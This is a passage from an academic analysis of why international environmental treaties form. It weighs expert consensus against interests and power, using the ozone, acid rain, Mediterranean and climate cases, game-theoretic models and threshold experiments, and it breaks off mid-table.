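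Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's scheme ranks countries against one another, so it is little help in predicting whether a treaty will form. Some countries will usually be classed as pushers even if none of them cares enough to act. The scheme is better at explaining what happens after a treaty. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta expect vulnerable countries to cut some emissions even if they never sign, which fits the finding that ratifying the sulphur protocols made no measurable difference to emissions.

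### What the ozone treaty was worth to the United States

The best evidence for the interest account is the American calculation on ozone. A commonly cited version is that halving CFC use would have cost the United States about 27 billion dollars and brought benefits in the trillions. EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988), the US Environmental Protection Agency's final estimate, has benefits of that size but lower costs. EPA had revised its costs after receiving comments on a draft of December 1987, so the 27 billion may come from an earlier version. The final estimate, in billions of 1985 dollars, counts costs up to 2075 and benefits to Americans born before then:

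| Measure | Benefits | Costs | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participating countries freeze CFC use | 3,314 | 7 | 3,307 |
| They halve CFC use | 3,488 | 13 | 3,475 |
| They halve CFC use and freeze halons, as in the Montreal Protocol | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
| The United States alone does the same | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |

Nearly all of the benefit of controlling ozone-destroying chemicals, such as the halons used to put out fires, comes from avoided skin cancer. EPA forecast that, without controls, ozone loss would cause 3.7 million extra deaths among Americans born before 2075, and it valued each life at 3 million dollars. It discounted future costs and benefits by only 2 per cent a year, which favours measures whose benefits come late. Even at 6 per cent, the avoided cancer deaths alone were worth about 12 times the cost of the controls.

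The costs in the table apply if industry adopts CFC-saving methods quickly. With slow adoption, the freeze would have cost 19 billion dollars instead of 7 billion. *The High Cost Of Cool*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against regulation, puts the cost of the later complete phase-out much higher, at between 44.5 and 99.4 billion dollars over a decade for American refrigeration and air conditioning alone. Even the upper figure is less than 3 per cent of the benefit that EPA expected from the weaker Montreal measures.

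By EPA's figures, the United States would have gained about 65 dollars for every dollar it spent even if no other country had followed. A government in that position would want to act alone if necessary, and a treaty would add 2.2 trillion dollars to its gains.

The order of events fits this account less well. An economic paper for a workshop on CFC controls did not try to estimate their costs (UNEP 1986). According to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Seeks Curbs on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*, EPA's head, Lee Thomas, had called for a 95 per cent cut about two years before the agency proposed its rules in December 1987. Yet *Statement of Eileen Claussen*, testimony that an EPA official drafted for the Senate in May 1987, still described the agency's analysis of costs and benefits as preliminary (Claussen 1987). EPA therefore seems to have wanted deep cuts before it knew what they would cost.

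The figures did matter within the administration, where some officials wanted to weaken the American position in the spring of 1987. In *Ozone Background Paper*, a memo of 15 May from the president's Council of Economic Advisers, Moore (1987) asked for a paragraph on benefits and costs in the paper for senior officials. The council's draft of the paragraph used EPA's forecast that a freeze and a 20 per cent cut would prevent about 993,000 American deaths from skin cancer, and that a further 30 per cent cut would prevent 78,700. Five days later, the Domestic Policy Council's *Stratospheric Ozone* (1987), drawing on EPA's assessment, described the costs of inaction as "potentially enormous".

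### DuPont's incentives

American industry also had reasons to accept a treaty. DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, but they brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue. It had studied substitutes in the 1970s but stopped around 1980, because they would cost more than CFCs and few customers would buy them unless governments restricted CFCs. A worldwide restriction would create a market for substitutes, and DuPont, with its large laboratories, could expect to win much of it.

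Producers could also profit from controls while they still sold CFCs. Federal Register's *Sunshine Act Meetings* (1987), the issue in which EPA proposed its rules, reports seven American producers. EPA calculated that scarcity would raise prices and transfer between $1.9 billion and $7.3 billion from customers by 2000. Existing companies would receive this money if EPA allotted them the production quotas. The industry's lobby, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, praised the proposal, although it expected costs of $5.5 billion by 2010. It mainly asked that other countries take part.

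These incentives alone do not explain DuPont's later behaviour. On 4 March 1988, its chairman told three senators that the science did not justify dramatic cuts. Twenty days later, after the NASA panel had reported ozone losses over the northern mid-latitudes, the company announced that it aimed to stop making CFCs altogether. Neither its revenue from CFCs nor its progress on substitutes can have changed much in that time. The company may have feared lawsuits or a damaged reputation as well as ozone loss, but the report would have prompted those fears too.

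### Trade restrictions, thresholds and payments

The EPA's calculation applied to a rich country with many fair-skinned citizens and the means to replace CFCs. Many other countries could expect to do best if everyone else gave up CFCs while they kept using them. The economist Scott Barrett argues that such countries join only if the treaty changes what they gain by staying out. He attributes much of the Montreal Protocol's success to its trade restrictions, its minimum participation rule and, later, its payments to poorer members.

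Suppose that controlling CFCs costs a country 5. Its own controls give it a health benefit of 2. It gains another 10 if most other countries control CFCs, whether or not it does. Trade restrictions between members and non-members cost it 6 if most other countries are on the opposite side.

| Treaty rules | The country's choice | Most others stay out | Most others join |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trade restrictions | Join | 2 − 5 = −3 | 10 + 2 − 5 = 7 |
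| | Stay out | 0 | 10 |
| Trade restrictions | Join | 2 − 5 − 6 = −9 | 7 |
| | Stay out | 0 | 10 − 6 = 4 |
| Trade restrictions and minimum participation | Join | 0 | 7 |
| | Stay out | 0 | 4 |

Without trade restrictions, a country does better by staying out whatever the others do. If every country reasons this way, nobody joins and each gets 0, although each would get 7 if they all joined. Trade restrictions make it worthwhile to join once most others have, but they hurt the countries that join first. A minimum participation rule removes that risk, because a country that ratifies early has no duties until enough others join. The Montreal Protocol required 11 ratifications, from countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption in 1986.

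A developing country whose people were only beginning to buy refrigerators might face a cost of 9 instead of 5. It would then get 3 by joining and 4 by staying out, so a payment of 2 would make joining the better choice. In 1990, the parties agreed to create a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs, and China and India joined within two years.

Barrett's argument weakens the case for expert consensus as an explanation, because a treaty with trade restrictions can work without every government believing the science. A government that thinks CFCs are harmless counts no health benefit from the treaty. If most others have joined, though, its payoff is −5 if it joins and −6 if it stays out, so it joins anyway. But Barrett's mechanism works only if a large enough group already wants the treaty, and the treaty's design cannot explain why the United States and the Nordic countries did.

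### Who gets the larger share

In the example above, every country wants the same treaty once enough of them have joined. In practice, states often agree that a common rule would help them all but prefer different rules. Krasner, whose definition of a regime most scholars use, argued in a 1991 article on global communications that the main problem in such cases is conflict over who gets what. Knowledge can show states that they would gain by cooperating, but it does not determine how they divide the gains, which Krasner thought depended on power.

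The lake that two countries pollute illustrates his point. Country A can protect the lake in country B at a cost of 50. If the lake is worth 110 to B, any payment from B to A between 50 and 110 leaves both better off than no agreement. Scientists can estimate the damage and modellers can find the cheapest cut, but neither can tell B whether to pay 55 or 105. The answer depends largely on which country can more easily do without an agreement. All these payments lie on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of outcomes in which neither side can gain unless the other loses.

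Sebenius (1992), in *Challenging conventional explanations of international cooperation*, finds Krasner's evidence of conflict over satellites and telecommunications persuasive but doubts that the resulting rules lay on the Pareto frontier, because Krasner would have to prove that no other rules would have been better for everyone. Hard bargaining can also prevent a deal that would benefit both sides. If A and B are negotiating to save a lake, and A holds out for 105 while B refuses to pay more than 60, the lake dies.

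Sebenius also objects to treating knowledge and power as separate explanations. New research changes what each side thinks an agreement is worth, and so changes the bargain. If scientists found that the lake was worth only 40 to B, no payment would suit both countries, whereas at 200 A could ask for more. He therefore describes an epistemic community as a natural coalition of "believers", whose main aim is to get a policy adopted rather than to gain materially. To prevail, they have to win over enough allies by changing what others expect from an agreement. Sebenius complains that Haas's approach has practically no theory of this bargaining.

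The Oslo Protocol on sulphur supports his argument. The RAINS modellers persuaded governments to calculate cuts from critical loads, but they did not determine how much Britain would cut by 2000. Britain negotiated ten more years to reach the guiding scenario's cut of about 80 per cent.

### Interests that governments learn from experts

Haas would reply to the interest account that officials often learn from specialists what their country's interests are. EPA's table supports him. The benefits of $3.6 trillion depend on a forecast that ozone would fall by half or more by the end of the twenty-first century if nobody restricted CFCs. EPA obtained this forecast by assuming that CFC use would grow until 2050 and feeding the projected use into an atmospheric model. A 1981 article in the Cato Institute's archive sets out the chemical industry's position that governments should wait until scientists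 had measured significant ozone losses. Officials who took that view in 1986, when ground stations showed no clear worldwide trend, would have had almost no benefits to put in the table.

Sprinz and Vaahtoranta partly accept this. They write that vulnerability alone may not move a government to act, but that a scientifically informed perception of risk can. They cite West Germany, which changed its policy on acid rain when its people learned of the damage to their forests. The example supports Haas more than they suggest, because the government acted on forecasts of forest death that were partly wrong.

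Dimitrov argues that if strong states simply produced the expert agreement they needed, as the power account holds, knowledge would be firmest where those states wanted a treaty. The richest democracies wanted a forest convention, yet scientists did not supply firm evidence that deforestation harmed other countries. Similarly, NASA, an agency of the strongest state in favour of controls, helped to fund the 1986 ozone assessment, yet the assessment reported no significant worldwide ozone loss. Governments can still influence which questions scientists study, as France did in the Mediterranean.

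Some governments also changed their positions while the balance of power stayed much the same. Algeria joined the Barcelona Convention in 1981, and West Germany began to support sulphur cuts in 1982. The European Community's move towards a 50 per cent cut in CFCs is weaker evidence against explanations based on power, because the Community faced possible American trade restrictions.

### Evidence that would separate the accounts

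Hasenclever and colleagues observe that supporters of each school usually try to prove its superiority rather than ask how the schools might complement one another. The cases encourage this, since strong interests, powerful backers and expert advice often occur together and each school can claim the same treaty. Some observations would nevertheless favour one account over the others:

| Observation | Account it favours | Closest case so far |
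|---|---|---|
| A government or company changes its position soon after a new finding, while its costs stay the same | Knowledge | DuPont, March 1988 |
| Countries with similar damage and costs take different positions because only some have experts in office | Knowledge | Mediterranean governments, though they differed in other ways |
| Emissions fall as much in countries that reject a treaty as in those that join | Interests | The sulphur protocols |
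| A government settles its position first and then funds only research that supports it | Interests | France and MED POL, in part |
| The final terms depart from the experts' proposal in favour of states that can most easily refuse | Power | Britain in the Oslo Protocol |

The interest account does not easily explain EPA's early support for a 95 per cent cut, or why many countries did little about sulphur whether their costs were high or low. Its supporters can explain West Germany's change of position on acid rain only if they count mistaken beliefs as interests, and they then need a theory of where beliefs come from. The power account poorly explains the Helsinki Protocol, which about 20 states signed without the United States or Britain, and the failure of the richest states to get the forest convention they asked for.

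The knowledge account does not easily explain the timing of the nuclear test ban, because experts agreed in 1958 on how to detect atmospheric tests, five years before the superpowers banned them. It also does little to explain why China and India joined the ozone treaties. Both had access to the findings of 1988, but they joined only after the parties had agreed to fund developing countries' compliance.

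## Whether consensus produces regimes or regimes produce consensus

In 1989 Haas argued that the Mediterranean plan succeeded because it gave marine scientists and ecologists more power inside their own governments, and they then brought national policies into line with it. In that part of his account, the regime came first and the experts' influence followed. An observer in the mid-1980s, seeing scientists in the ministries and pollution rules in force, could easily have concluded that the scientists had produced the whole arrangement.

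### Four explanations and the order of events each predicts

Expert consensus and a treaty may occur together because experts persuaded governments, because the treaty produced the consensus, because each strengthened the other, or because something else, such as public alarm, caused both.

| Explanation | Order of events to expect | Closest case |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus causes the regime | Experts agree, governments change their positions, and a treaty or stricter rules follow | The complete phase-out of CFCs, 1988 to 1990 |
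| The regime causes the consensus | Governments conclude a treaty that pays for research, and experts agree afterwards | Mediterranean pollution from land, after 1976 |
| Each strengthens the other | Partial agreement, a weak treaty, fuller agreement, stricter rules | Acid rain in Europe, 1977 to 1994 |
| A third factor causes both | An accident or alarm, after which research and negotiations start without waiting for each other | Nuclear fallout, after 1954 |

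In the fallout case, the Bravo test prompted both Nehru's call for a halt to testing and the creation of UNSCEAR, the UN's radiation committee. The demand for a ban and much of the scientific work therefore began with the same event. The superpowers started negotiating in 1958, while scientists still disagreed about the death toll from fallout.

Public alarm is a separate cause only if it did not come from the experts. West Germans feared for their forests because a soil scientist had warned them and newspapers had repeated the warning, so their alarm was one way the science reached ministers.

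The ozone case is harder to classify. *The role of expertise in governance processes*, by the sociologist Reiner Grundmann, gives much of the credit to scientists who campaigned in public, above all Rowland. James Lovelock, a British scientist who opposed early CFC controls, told Grundmann that without Rowland's campaigning, politicians would probably never have treated the problem as serious. From 1985, the campaigners could cite an observed ozone hole instead of a forecast.

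Grundmann also thinks DuPont had limited its own options. In a full-page newspaper advertisement in 1975, the company promised to stop making CFCs if "reputable evidence" showed that they harmed health by depleting ozone. In 1986, before scientists could explain the ozone hole, it signalled that it would no longer oppose international controls. But the promise cannot have constrained it much, since it still opposed dramatic cuts in early March 1988.

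### Governments as sponsors of the experts

Regimes could plausibly produce consensus, because governments founded and still fund many of the bodies through which experts reach agreement. Members of the acid rain convention finance its monitoring network, EMEP, and the Mediterranean plan trained many of the people who measured the sea's pollution. The US Congress directed NASA to study the upper atmosphere in 1975, a year after Molina and Rowland published their theory. The Montreal Protocol requires its parties to have the science reviewed at least every four years, and the evidence they use to tighten the rules comes largely from these reviews.

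A sponsor may simply make agreement possible by paying for instruments and getting laboratories to use the same methods. Experts are then free to reach unwelcome conclusions, as they did in the 1986 ozone assessment. A sponsor can also steer the research, as France did in the Mediterranean.

To show that a regime produced a consensus, a researcher would have to compare the scientists it supported with similar scientists it did not support. If both groups reached consensus at about the same pace, the regime probably added little. The comparison is difficult because scientists in the two groups read one another's papers.

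In *Learning to Learn* (1995), Peter Haas and his father, the political scientist Ernst Haas, describe how experts and international organisations can strengthen each other. They call information about causes and effects *consensual knowledge* if the relevant profession generally accepts it as true. Rival groups of experts compete for posts in national bureaucracies. A group that wins over one government may then win over others and, with them, an international organisation. Or it may start with the organisation's secretariat and use technical and financial aid to reach governments, in which case an international body spreads the consensus to states that did not hold it before.

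Haas and Haas argue that expert consensus can produce a regime only if a coalition of the most powerful member states accepts the experts' programme; the votes of many weak states are not enough. They also concede that consensual knowledge is "not absolutely essential" to an organisation's programme, because competing theories can also make officials rethink past failures. They add that knowledge rarely stays consensual once it leaves the group that produced it, and they would expect an international order built on it to be stable for perhaps a decade.

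*Epistemic communities, world order, and the creation of a reflective research program* (1992), the closing essay in the journal issue on epistemic communities, also comes close to the view that experts and regimes strengthen each other. It holds that experts' influence persists mainly through the institutions they help to create. On this account, experts need not agree completely when a regime forms, but they need enough influence then to shape the institutions that will later employ them.

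### Framing and co-production

Litfin doubts that scholars can separate the influence of knowledge from that of power. In her account of the ozone treaties, each affects the other, and much depends on *framing*, the choice of which facts describe a problem and which question they are supposed to answer. India Environment Portal's *Science backs the politically correct* (1995), a review of her book, notes that Haas expects experts to gain influence by taking official posts, whereas Litfin attributes it to their powers of persuasion. In her view, those powers depend on the rival ways of describing the problem available at the time. Like Haas, she credits a small group who had few conventional political or economic resources.

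The amount of chlorine in the atmosphere is a good example of framing. Forecasts of ozone loss varied widely in the 1980s, but estimates of how much CFC would build up in the air were much firmer, because they required only the yearly emissions and the time the gas lasts:

yearly change in the stock = emissions − stock ÷ lifetime

In the mid-1980s the air held roughly 8 million tonnes of CFC-12, a common refrigerant. The gas lasts about 100 years, so about 80,000 tonnes broke down each year, while factories and leaking equipment released about 450,000 tonnes. Emissions therefore had to fall by about 82 per cent to stop the stock from growing, close to the 85 per cent that EPA's analysts estimated. If emissions had fallen by half, about 225,000 tonnes would still have entered the air each year, nearly three times the amount breaking down.

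A 50 per cent cut could therefore seem bold to a delegate who looked at the ozone forecasts and inadequate to one who looked at the stock of chlorine, although both had the same evidence. Brokers who could choose the measure had some influence over which policy seemed reasonable. According to India Environment Portal, environmental groups learned this after Montreal and gained influence by defining issues in terms of scientific assessments.

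In *States of Knowledge* (2004), Sheila Jasanoff, who studies the relations between science, law and politics, argues that societies develop their knowledge of the world and their ways of governing it together, so neither simply causes the other. She calls this *co-production*. In an earlier book, she observed that scientific advisers seem at times "painfully aware" that they are mixing evidence with social and political judgment.

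Co-production differs from mutual strengthening. A treaty and a consensus that strengthen each other are still separate things, and a historian can date each of them. Jasanoff doubts that they can be separated so cleanly. A critical load, for example, combines soil chemistry with choices about which land to protect. Governments commissioned maps of critical loads for use in negotiations, and the maps then defined what the negotiations were about.

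*The Role of Science in Environmental Regimes*, by the sociologists Lidskog and Sundqvist (2002), applies this view to the acid rain convention, one of the most science-based regimes. They argue that knowledge never moves freely from scientists to governments, that people negotiate the value of science, and that science and policy produce each other. The usual explanation for the convention's success, which Grennfelt, Lidskog and colleagues summarise in the workshop report *Towards Robust European Air Pollution Policies*, is less theoretical: scientists and policymakers had a close relationship. Haas could accept that explanation as readily as Jasanoff.

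Co-production predicts no particular order of events, so dates cannot be evidence against it. It also does not easily explain why the FAO's forest surveys, which governments also commissioned, led to no treaty. For the causal question, it is mainly useful as a warning against coding "science" and "policy" as if each had developed alone. Few people have combined the two approaches. Lidskog and Sundqvist (2012) report in *Does science matter?* that scholars of international relations and scholars of science have studied environmental treaties largely in isolation from each other.

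### What four comparative projects found

In *Science and Politics in International Environmental Regimes* (2000), Andresen, Skodvin and colleagues compared five cases: whaling, land-based pollution of the north-east Atlantic, acid rain, ozone and climate change. Besides whether a consensus existed, they examined whether policymakers treated the research as relevant, accepted its conclusions and acted on them. Governments often accepted the conclusions without acting on them. The team concluded that firm evidence helps but is neither necessary nor sufficient for joint action. How governments organised scientific advice also mattered, though less than how sharply their interests conflicted.

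*Learning to Manage Global Environmental Risks* (2001), by an international team called the Social Learning Group and led by William Clark of Harvard, traces responses to acid rain, ozone loss and climate change from 1957 to 1992. It covers nine countries, the European Community and international organisations, and records activities such as assessing and monitoring each risk, studying responses and setting goals. The study found that scientific work usually built up for a decade or more with little public notice, and that attention and political action then rose abruptly, often in several countries at once. Slow learning before a treaty fits the view that knowledge matters, but the sudden rise suggests that something other than the state of knowledge determined when political action came.

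*Global Environmental Assessments* (2006), edited by Mitchell, Clark, Cash and Dickson, examined when formal scientific assessments have influence. The cases ranged from acid rain in Eastern Europe to seasonal climate forecasts for farmers in Zimbabwe. The editors used the same three tests as Haas (salience, credibility and legitimacy) but treated them as judgments that each audience makes for itself, so a report that is credible in Oslo may be seen in Warsaw as serving foreign interests. Many assessments had little direct effect, and those with influence often gained it through the writing process, in which officials and local experts took part. This supports the idea that joint work creates agreement, though the studies measured influence on particular audiences and not whether a treaty formed.

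Breitmeier, Young and Zürn built the largest of the four data sets, the International Regimes Database, and analyzed it in *Analyzing International Environmental Regimes* (2006). Specialists on each of its 23 regimes answered a long standard questionnaire, with questions on how well people understood the problem, how that understanding changed, and how much the regime contributed. By their ratings, understanding usually improved while the regime operated, and the regime's own research and monitoring helped. This is the best evidence beyond single cases that regimes produce consensus. But the specialists were judging in retrospect. The ratings also cover only regimes that already existed, so they cannot show whether agreement helps a regime to form.

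### Few cases, missing failures and hindsight

Dimitrov's comparison does include failures, but it covers only four hazards. If two treaties were assigned to the four hazards at random, the result would match his theory one time in six. The match could plausibly be chance, so the case for his theory depends on the details of each negotiation.

Studies limited to successful treaties have a worse problem. Suppose that experts agree on 80 of 100 hazards and that governments conclude treaties on 40 of the 100 without listening to any expert. Experts will have agreed on about 32 of those 40, which looks like strong evidence of their influence. Researchers would discover the mistake only by checking the other 60 hazards, because experts would have agreed on about 80 per cent of those too.

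Larger data sets do not remove this difficulty if they contain only treaties. Mitchell and colleagues (2020) described a database of more than 3,000 environmental agreements, but a list of agreements omits cases where no regime formed. Even the line between success and failure can be unclear. In *Empty Institutions in Global Environmental Politics* (2020), Dimitrov argues that governments sometimes create international bodies without the power to make policy, and he counts the UN Forum on Forests among them. A researcher who coded the forum as a regime would count Dimitrov's main example of failure as a success.

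How researchers decide who counts as an expert can also predetermine the answer. *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a diagram based on Haas's study, lists Rowland, Molina and Farman, but also Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, and John Negroponte, an assistant secretary of state. If officials like these count as members, evidence that the community wanted a treaty is partly evidence that the American government wanted one.

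Hindsight makes past agreement look firmer than it was. The political scientist Pielke, in *More Problems With the FJC Science Manual for Federal Judges*, disputes the claim, in a chapter of a manual for American judges, that consensus motivated action on ozone. Morris (2021), in *How the Montreal Protocol Applied The Age-Old Philosophy of the Precautionary Principle*, likewise stresses that a legal petition forced EPA to plan for controls long before the science was certain, though the lawyer who drafted the petition advised on the paper. Benedick (2005), in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, chose his words carefully when he told the Senate that his task in 1985 had been to work toward a treaty on substances "suspected" of depleting ozone.

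### The ozone dates as a test

Pielke is right if consensus means agreement that CFCs had already thinned the ozone layer, but chemists and doctors had agreed earlier on what CFCs could do. If each agreement is dated from the first major international review that recorded it, agreement on the mechanism and its main health consequences dates from 1986, and agreement on measured losses and CFCs' role in them dates from March 1988.

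| Step in the regime | Agreement on mechanism and consequences, 1986 | Agreement on measured losses and their cause, 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention, March 1985 | Recorded about a year later | Three years later |
| Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | More than a year earlier | Six months later |
| London phase-out, June 1990 | About four years earlier | Two years earlier |

The ozone case can support the claim that consensus causes regimes, that regimes come first, or that the two alternate, depending on which dates are used for the consensus and the regime. The scientific agreement of 1988 came too late to cause the Montreal Protocol of 1987, so a historian who credits "the scientific consensus" with that treaty has to mean the narrower agreement of 1986.

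The dates cannot show that the 1986 agreement caused the protocol. The ozone hole may have helped produce both the treaty and the later consensus, since it alarmed delegates and prompted the expeditions that identified chlorine as the cause, though the Toronto group already wanted controls. Governments may also pay for an assessment because they expect to negotiate, in which case the planned treaty causes the research even though the research comes first. Records of why officials commissioned the work would help more than exact dates would.

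### Agreement through shared work and agreement by exclusion

If regimes help to create consensus, the value of that consensus depends on how they do it. The philosopher Boaz Miller proposed three conditions in a 2013 article for inferring that a consensus rests on knowledge: those who agree share standards of evidence, their evidence comes from several independent lines, and they are socially diverse. Miller's conditions, together with the cases, suggest some signs to look for:

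| What to check | Shared work | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Rival explanations | Somebody tests them and publishes the results | They disappear without a test |
| Critics | They keep their posts and can still publish | They lose jobs, funding or access |
| Supporters | They have different funders, countries and methods | They depend on one sponsor |
| Doubts | Reports give ranges and change with new evidence | Reports leave doubts out, and conclusions stay fixed |

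The research on the Antarctic ozone hole has most of the signs of shared work. The two theories competing with the chlorine theory made predictions that the Antarctic expeditions could check. If ozone-poor air had risen from below, it would have brought more nitrous oxide, a gas from the lower atmosphere, but aircraft found unusually little of it in 1987. The solar-cycle theory required plenty of nitrogen oxides, but the 1986 expedition found them scarce. Both theories lost support because their predictions failed, and the scientists who had proposed them were free to keep arguing.

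Soviet biology in 1948 is the clearest case of exclusion. At the agricultural academy's August meeting, the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, announced that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved his report. Several geneticists recanted before the meeting closed, and the authorities then dismissed many others. A survey of Soviet biologists a year later would have found broad agreement.

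Most cases are less clear. Journals and panels reject bad work every day, and people whose work is rejected often complain of censorship, so a complaint proves little. The treatment of competent critics is better evidence. Rosenqvist's attack on the Norwegian acid rain programme, for instance, led to more field experiments. An advisory body may also reach unanimity by leaving out disputed matters, which excludes no one but may lead readers to mistake silence for agreement. The IPCC is under pressure to do this because governments approve its summaries line by line.

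## Agreement on the hazard but not the remedy: climate change

Climate change is a clear case of agreement on a hazard without agreement on the remedy. IPCC member governments have approved increasingly firm statements that people are warming the planet, but they have not accepted stricter limits on their emissions. In 1997, when the panel had found only a "discernible" human influence on the climate, industrial countries agreed to binding emissions cuts. By 2021, when the panel called that influence "unequivocal", the last of those commitments had expired.

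### What the IPCC found and what governments signed

In its first report, in 1990, the panel was certain that emissions were adding greenhouse gases to the air and would cause further warming. It could not tell whether they had caused the warming measured so far, which was about as large as natural swings in temperature. Over the next three decades it became much surer that they had. Since 2001 it has used a fixed scale, on which "likely" means a chance of at least 66 per cent, "very likely" at least 90 per cent and "extremely likely" at least 95 per cent.

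| IPCC report | Finding on human causation | What governments did next |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Observed warming could still be natural | Framework convention, 1992: an aim, no binding limits |
| 1995 | Evidence suggests a "discernible human influence" | Kyoto Protocol, 1997: binding limits for industrial countries |
| 2001 | Greenhouse gases likely caused most recent warming | Kyoto took effect in 2005 without the United States |
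| 2007 | Very likely | Copenhagen Accord, 2009: voluntary pledges |
| 2013 | Humans extremely likely the main cause | Paris Agreement, 2015: a duty to make pledges, but no duty to meet them |
| 2021 | Human influence "unequivocal" | No new treaty |

The Kyoto Protocol required industrial countries to cut their emissions by an average of about 5 per cent below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012, but set no limits for developing countries. Five months before governments adopted it, the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against joining any such treaty that exempted developing countries. President Bill Clinton signed the protocol but never asked the Senate to approve it. Canada, which was far above its limit, announced in 2011 that it would leave. A second round of limits covered 2013 to 2020 but took legal effect only on the last day of 2020.

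Firmer scientific agreement on the hazard was not enough to produce stricter climate rules. Limits on emissions did not tighten after 1997, as the limits on CFCs had after 1988. Better science probably did not weaken the treaties, since there were other causes. Kyoto bound only industrial countries, whose share of world emissions was shrinking, so later treaties had to bring in countries such as China and India, which refused binding limits. Fossil fuels were also much harder to replace than CFCs, and oil and coal companies paid for campaigns to cast doubt on the science, as tobacco companies had done.

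### How governments approve a summary

Scientists write the IPCC's reports, which run to thousands of pages. Governments accept the full text as a whole, but their delegates go through the summary for policymakers line by line in a closed meeting until nobody objects to any sentence. The scientists attend and can refuse a change that contradicts the underlying chapters. According to Rhein-Zeitung's *Klimawandel* (2026), the approved findings then count as facts that all governments recognise. *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026) gives this as one reason the reports carry weight with governments.

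Approval also gives each government a chance to remove what it dislikes. In 1995 Saudi Arabia and Kuwait contested the sentence on human influence at length before the meeting settled on the word "discernible". In 2014 delegates cut most of a passage on international cooperation from the summary on reducing emissions, along with graphs that grouped countries' emissions by income. The economist Robert Stavins, who helped lead the chapter on cooperation, complained that delegates would accept only text that suited their positions in the treaty talks. The full report kept the material. Months earlier, the same governments had approved the finding that humans were extremely likely to be the main cause of warming, so they resisted the science mainly where it affected who should act.

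### Disputes that research cannot settle

Researchers can calculate each country's fair share of the cost of addressing climate change only after someone has chosen a rule for sharing it. The United States has produced about a quarter of all the carbon dioxide ever released from fossil fuels, and India about 3 or 4 per cent, but India now emits more each year than any country except China and the United States. A rule based on past emissions puts most of the burden on rich countries, while one based on present emissions shifts much of it to Asia. Choosing between these rules requires deciding whether people owe something for the emissions of earlier generations.

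How fast to cut emissions depends partly on how much weight to give people not yet born. In a 2006 review for the British government, the economist Nicholas Stern discounted future damage by about 1.4 per cent a year, partly because he thought it wrong to count people for less merely because they live later. William Nordhaus, an American economist, used about 4 per cent, closer to the returns that investors earn. Damage of 1,000 billion dollars a century from now is worth about 250 billion today at Stern's rate and about 20 billion at Nordhaus's. Stern therefore called for deep cuts at once, while Nordhaus recommended a gradual start. Better forecasts of economic growth would reduce their disagreement but not end it.

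Governments also disagree over technologies. Engineers can estimate the cost of nuclear power or of carbon capture, which traps carbon dioxide before it leaves a chimney. People who accept the same estimates can still differ over whether to run a small risk of a nuclear accident, or whether to count on removing carbon from the air later, which would leave their children to deal with the consequences if it failed.

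Countries still disagree over who should check that they keep their promises. At Copenhagen the United States wanted outside verification of China's cuts, which China regarded as an intrusion on its sovereignty. The Paris Agreement provides for expert reviews of national reports but requires the reviews to be "non-intrusive" and "non-punitive". Researchers can find out how often countries misreport their emissions, but governments have to decide how much control to give up to reassure others.

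### A game with an uncertain threshold

Even if governments settled these disputes, they would still have to decide how much to cut in total. In a 2013 paper Barrett, the economist who explained the trade rules of the ozone treaty, argued that this would be easy if everyone knew the point at which warming turned catastrophic. Each country would cut its share for fear of crossing that point, and this fear would enforce the agreement. But scientists can give only a range for any such point, a problem known as threshold uncertainty. A simple game shows its effect.

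Suppose ten players each lose 20 if their total emissions cuts fall short of 100, and each unit of cuts costs the player who makes it 1. If each player cuts 10, everyone pays 10 and avoids the loss. A player who cuts less saves at most 10 but then loses 20, so nobody has a reason to deviate. Cutting nothing is also stable, since no player would pay 100 alone to avoid a loss of 20. But everyone prefers the first outcome, and the players need only trust one another to aim for it.

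Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 50 to 150. Within that range, each extra unit of cuts lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 percentage point. On average, that saves the ten players 2 between them, but it saves the player who pays for it only 0.2 (1 per cent of 20), so no player acting alone would spend 1 on it.

| What the players do | Total cuts | Chance of catastrophe | Expected cost to each |
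|---|---|---|---|
| All cut 15 | 150 | 0 per cent | 15 |
| Nine cut 15, one cuts nothing | 135 | 15 per cent | 18 for the nine, 3 for the other |
| Eight cut 15, two cut nothing | 120 | 30 per cent | 21 for the eight, 6 for the other two |
| Nobody cuts | 0 | 100 per cent | 20 |

Every player is better off if all cut fully than if nobody cuts. But a player who stops cutting saves 15 and adds only 3 to their own expected loss. Once two have stopped, the other eight are worse off than if nobody had cut anything, so they have a strong incentive to stop too, and cooperation collapses.

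Cooperation is stable only if the range of possible thresholds is no wider than 20, for instance from 90 to 110, because each extra unit a player cuts reduces that player's expected loss by 20 divided by the width of the range. Uncertainty about the loss matters much less. If the threshold is known to be 100 and the loss could be anything from 10 to 30, the average loss is still 20, and a risk-neutral player will still cut 10.

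### The threshold experiments

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this reasoning on 400 students in Magdeburg, who played for cash in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 each and ten expensive ones at €1 each. Each chip represented a cut in emissions and earned every group member €0.05. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, each member lost €15. Meeting a threshold of 150 chips cost each student €6 if they shared the purchase equally. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, but neither was binding.

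With a threshold of exactly 150, eight of the ten groups avoided the loss. In the two that failed, one player bought far less than promised. When the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups succeeded. When the threshold could lie anywhere from 100 to 200, groups bought only 77 chips on average. Nine of the ten were certain to suffer the loss, and the tenth had a 93 per cent chance of it. These groups had proposed higher targets than groups that knew the threshold, and most of their members bought less than they had pledged.

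The two economists then varied the width of the range. Their model predicted that cooperation would fail once the range was wider than 15.8 chips, which is the loss of €15 divided by the €0.95 that an expensive chip costs its buyer after the €0.05 return. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, reported these results:

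| Range of the threshold | Groups, out of ten, sure to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 | 98 per cent |
| 145 to 155 | 4 (the others had at least a 30 per cent chance) | 80 per cent |
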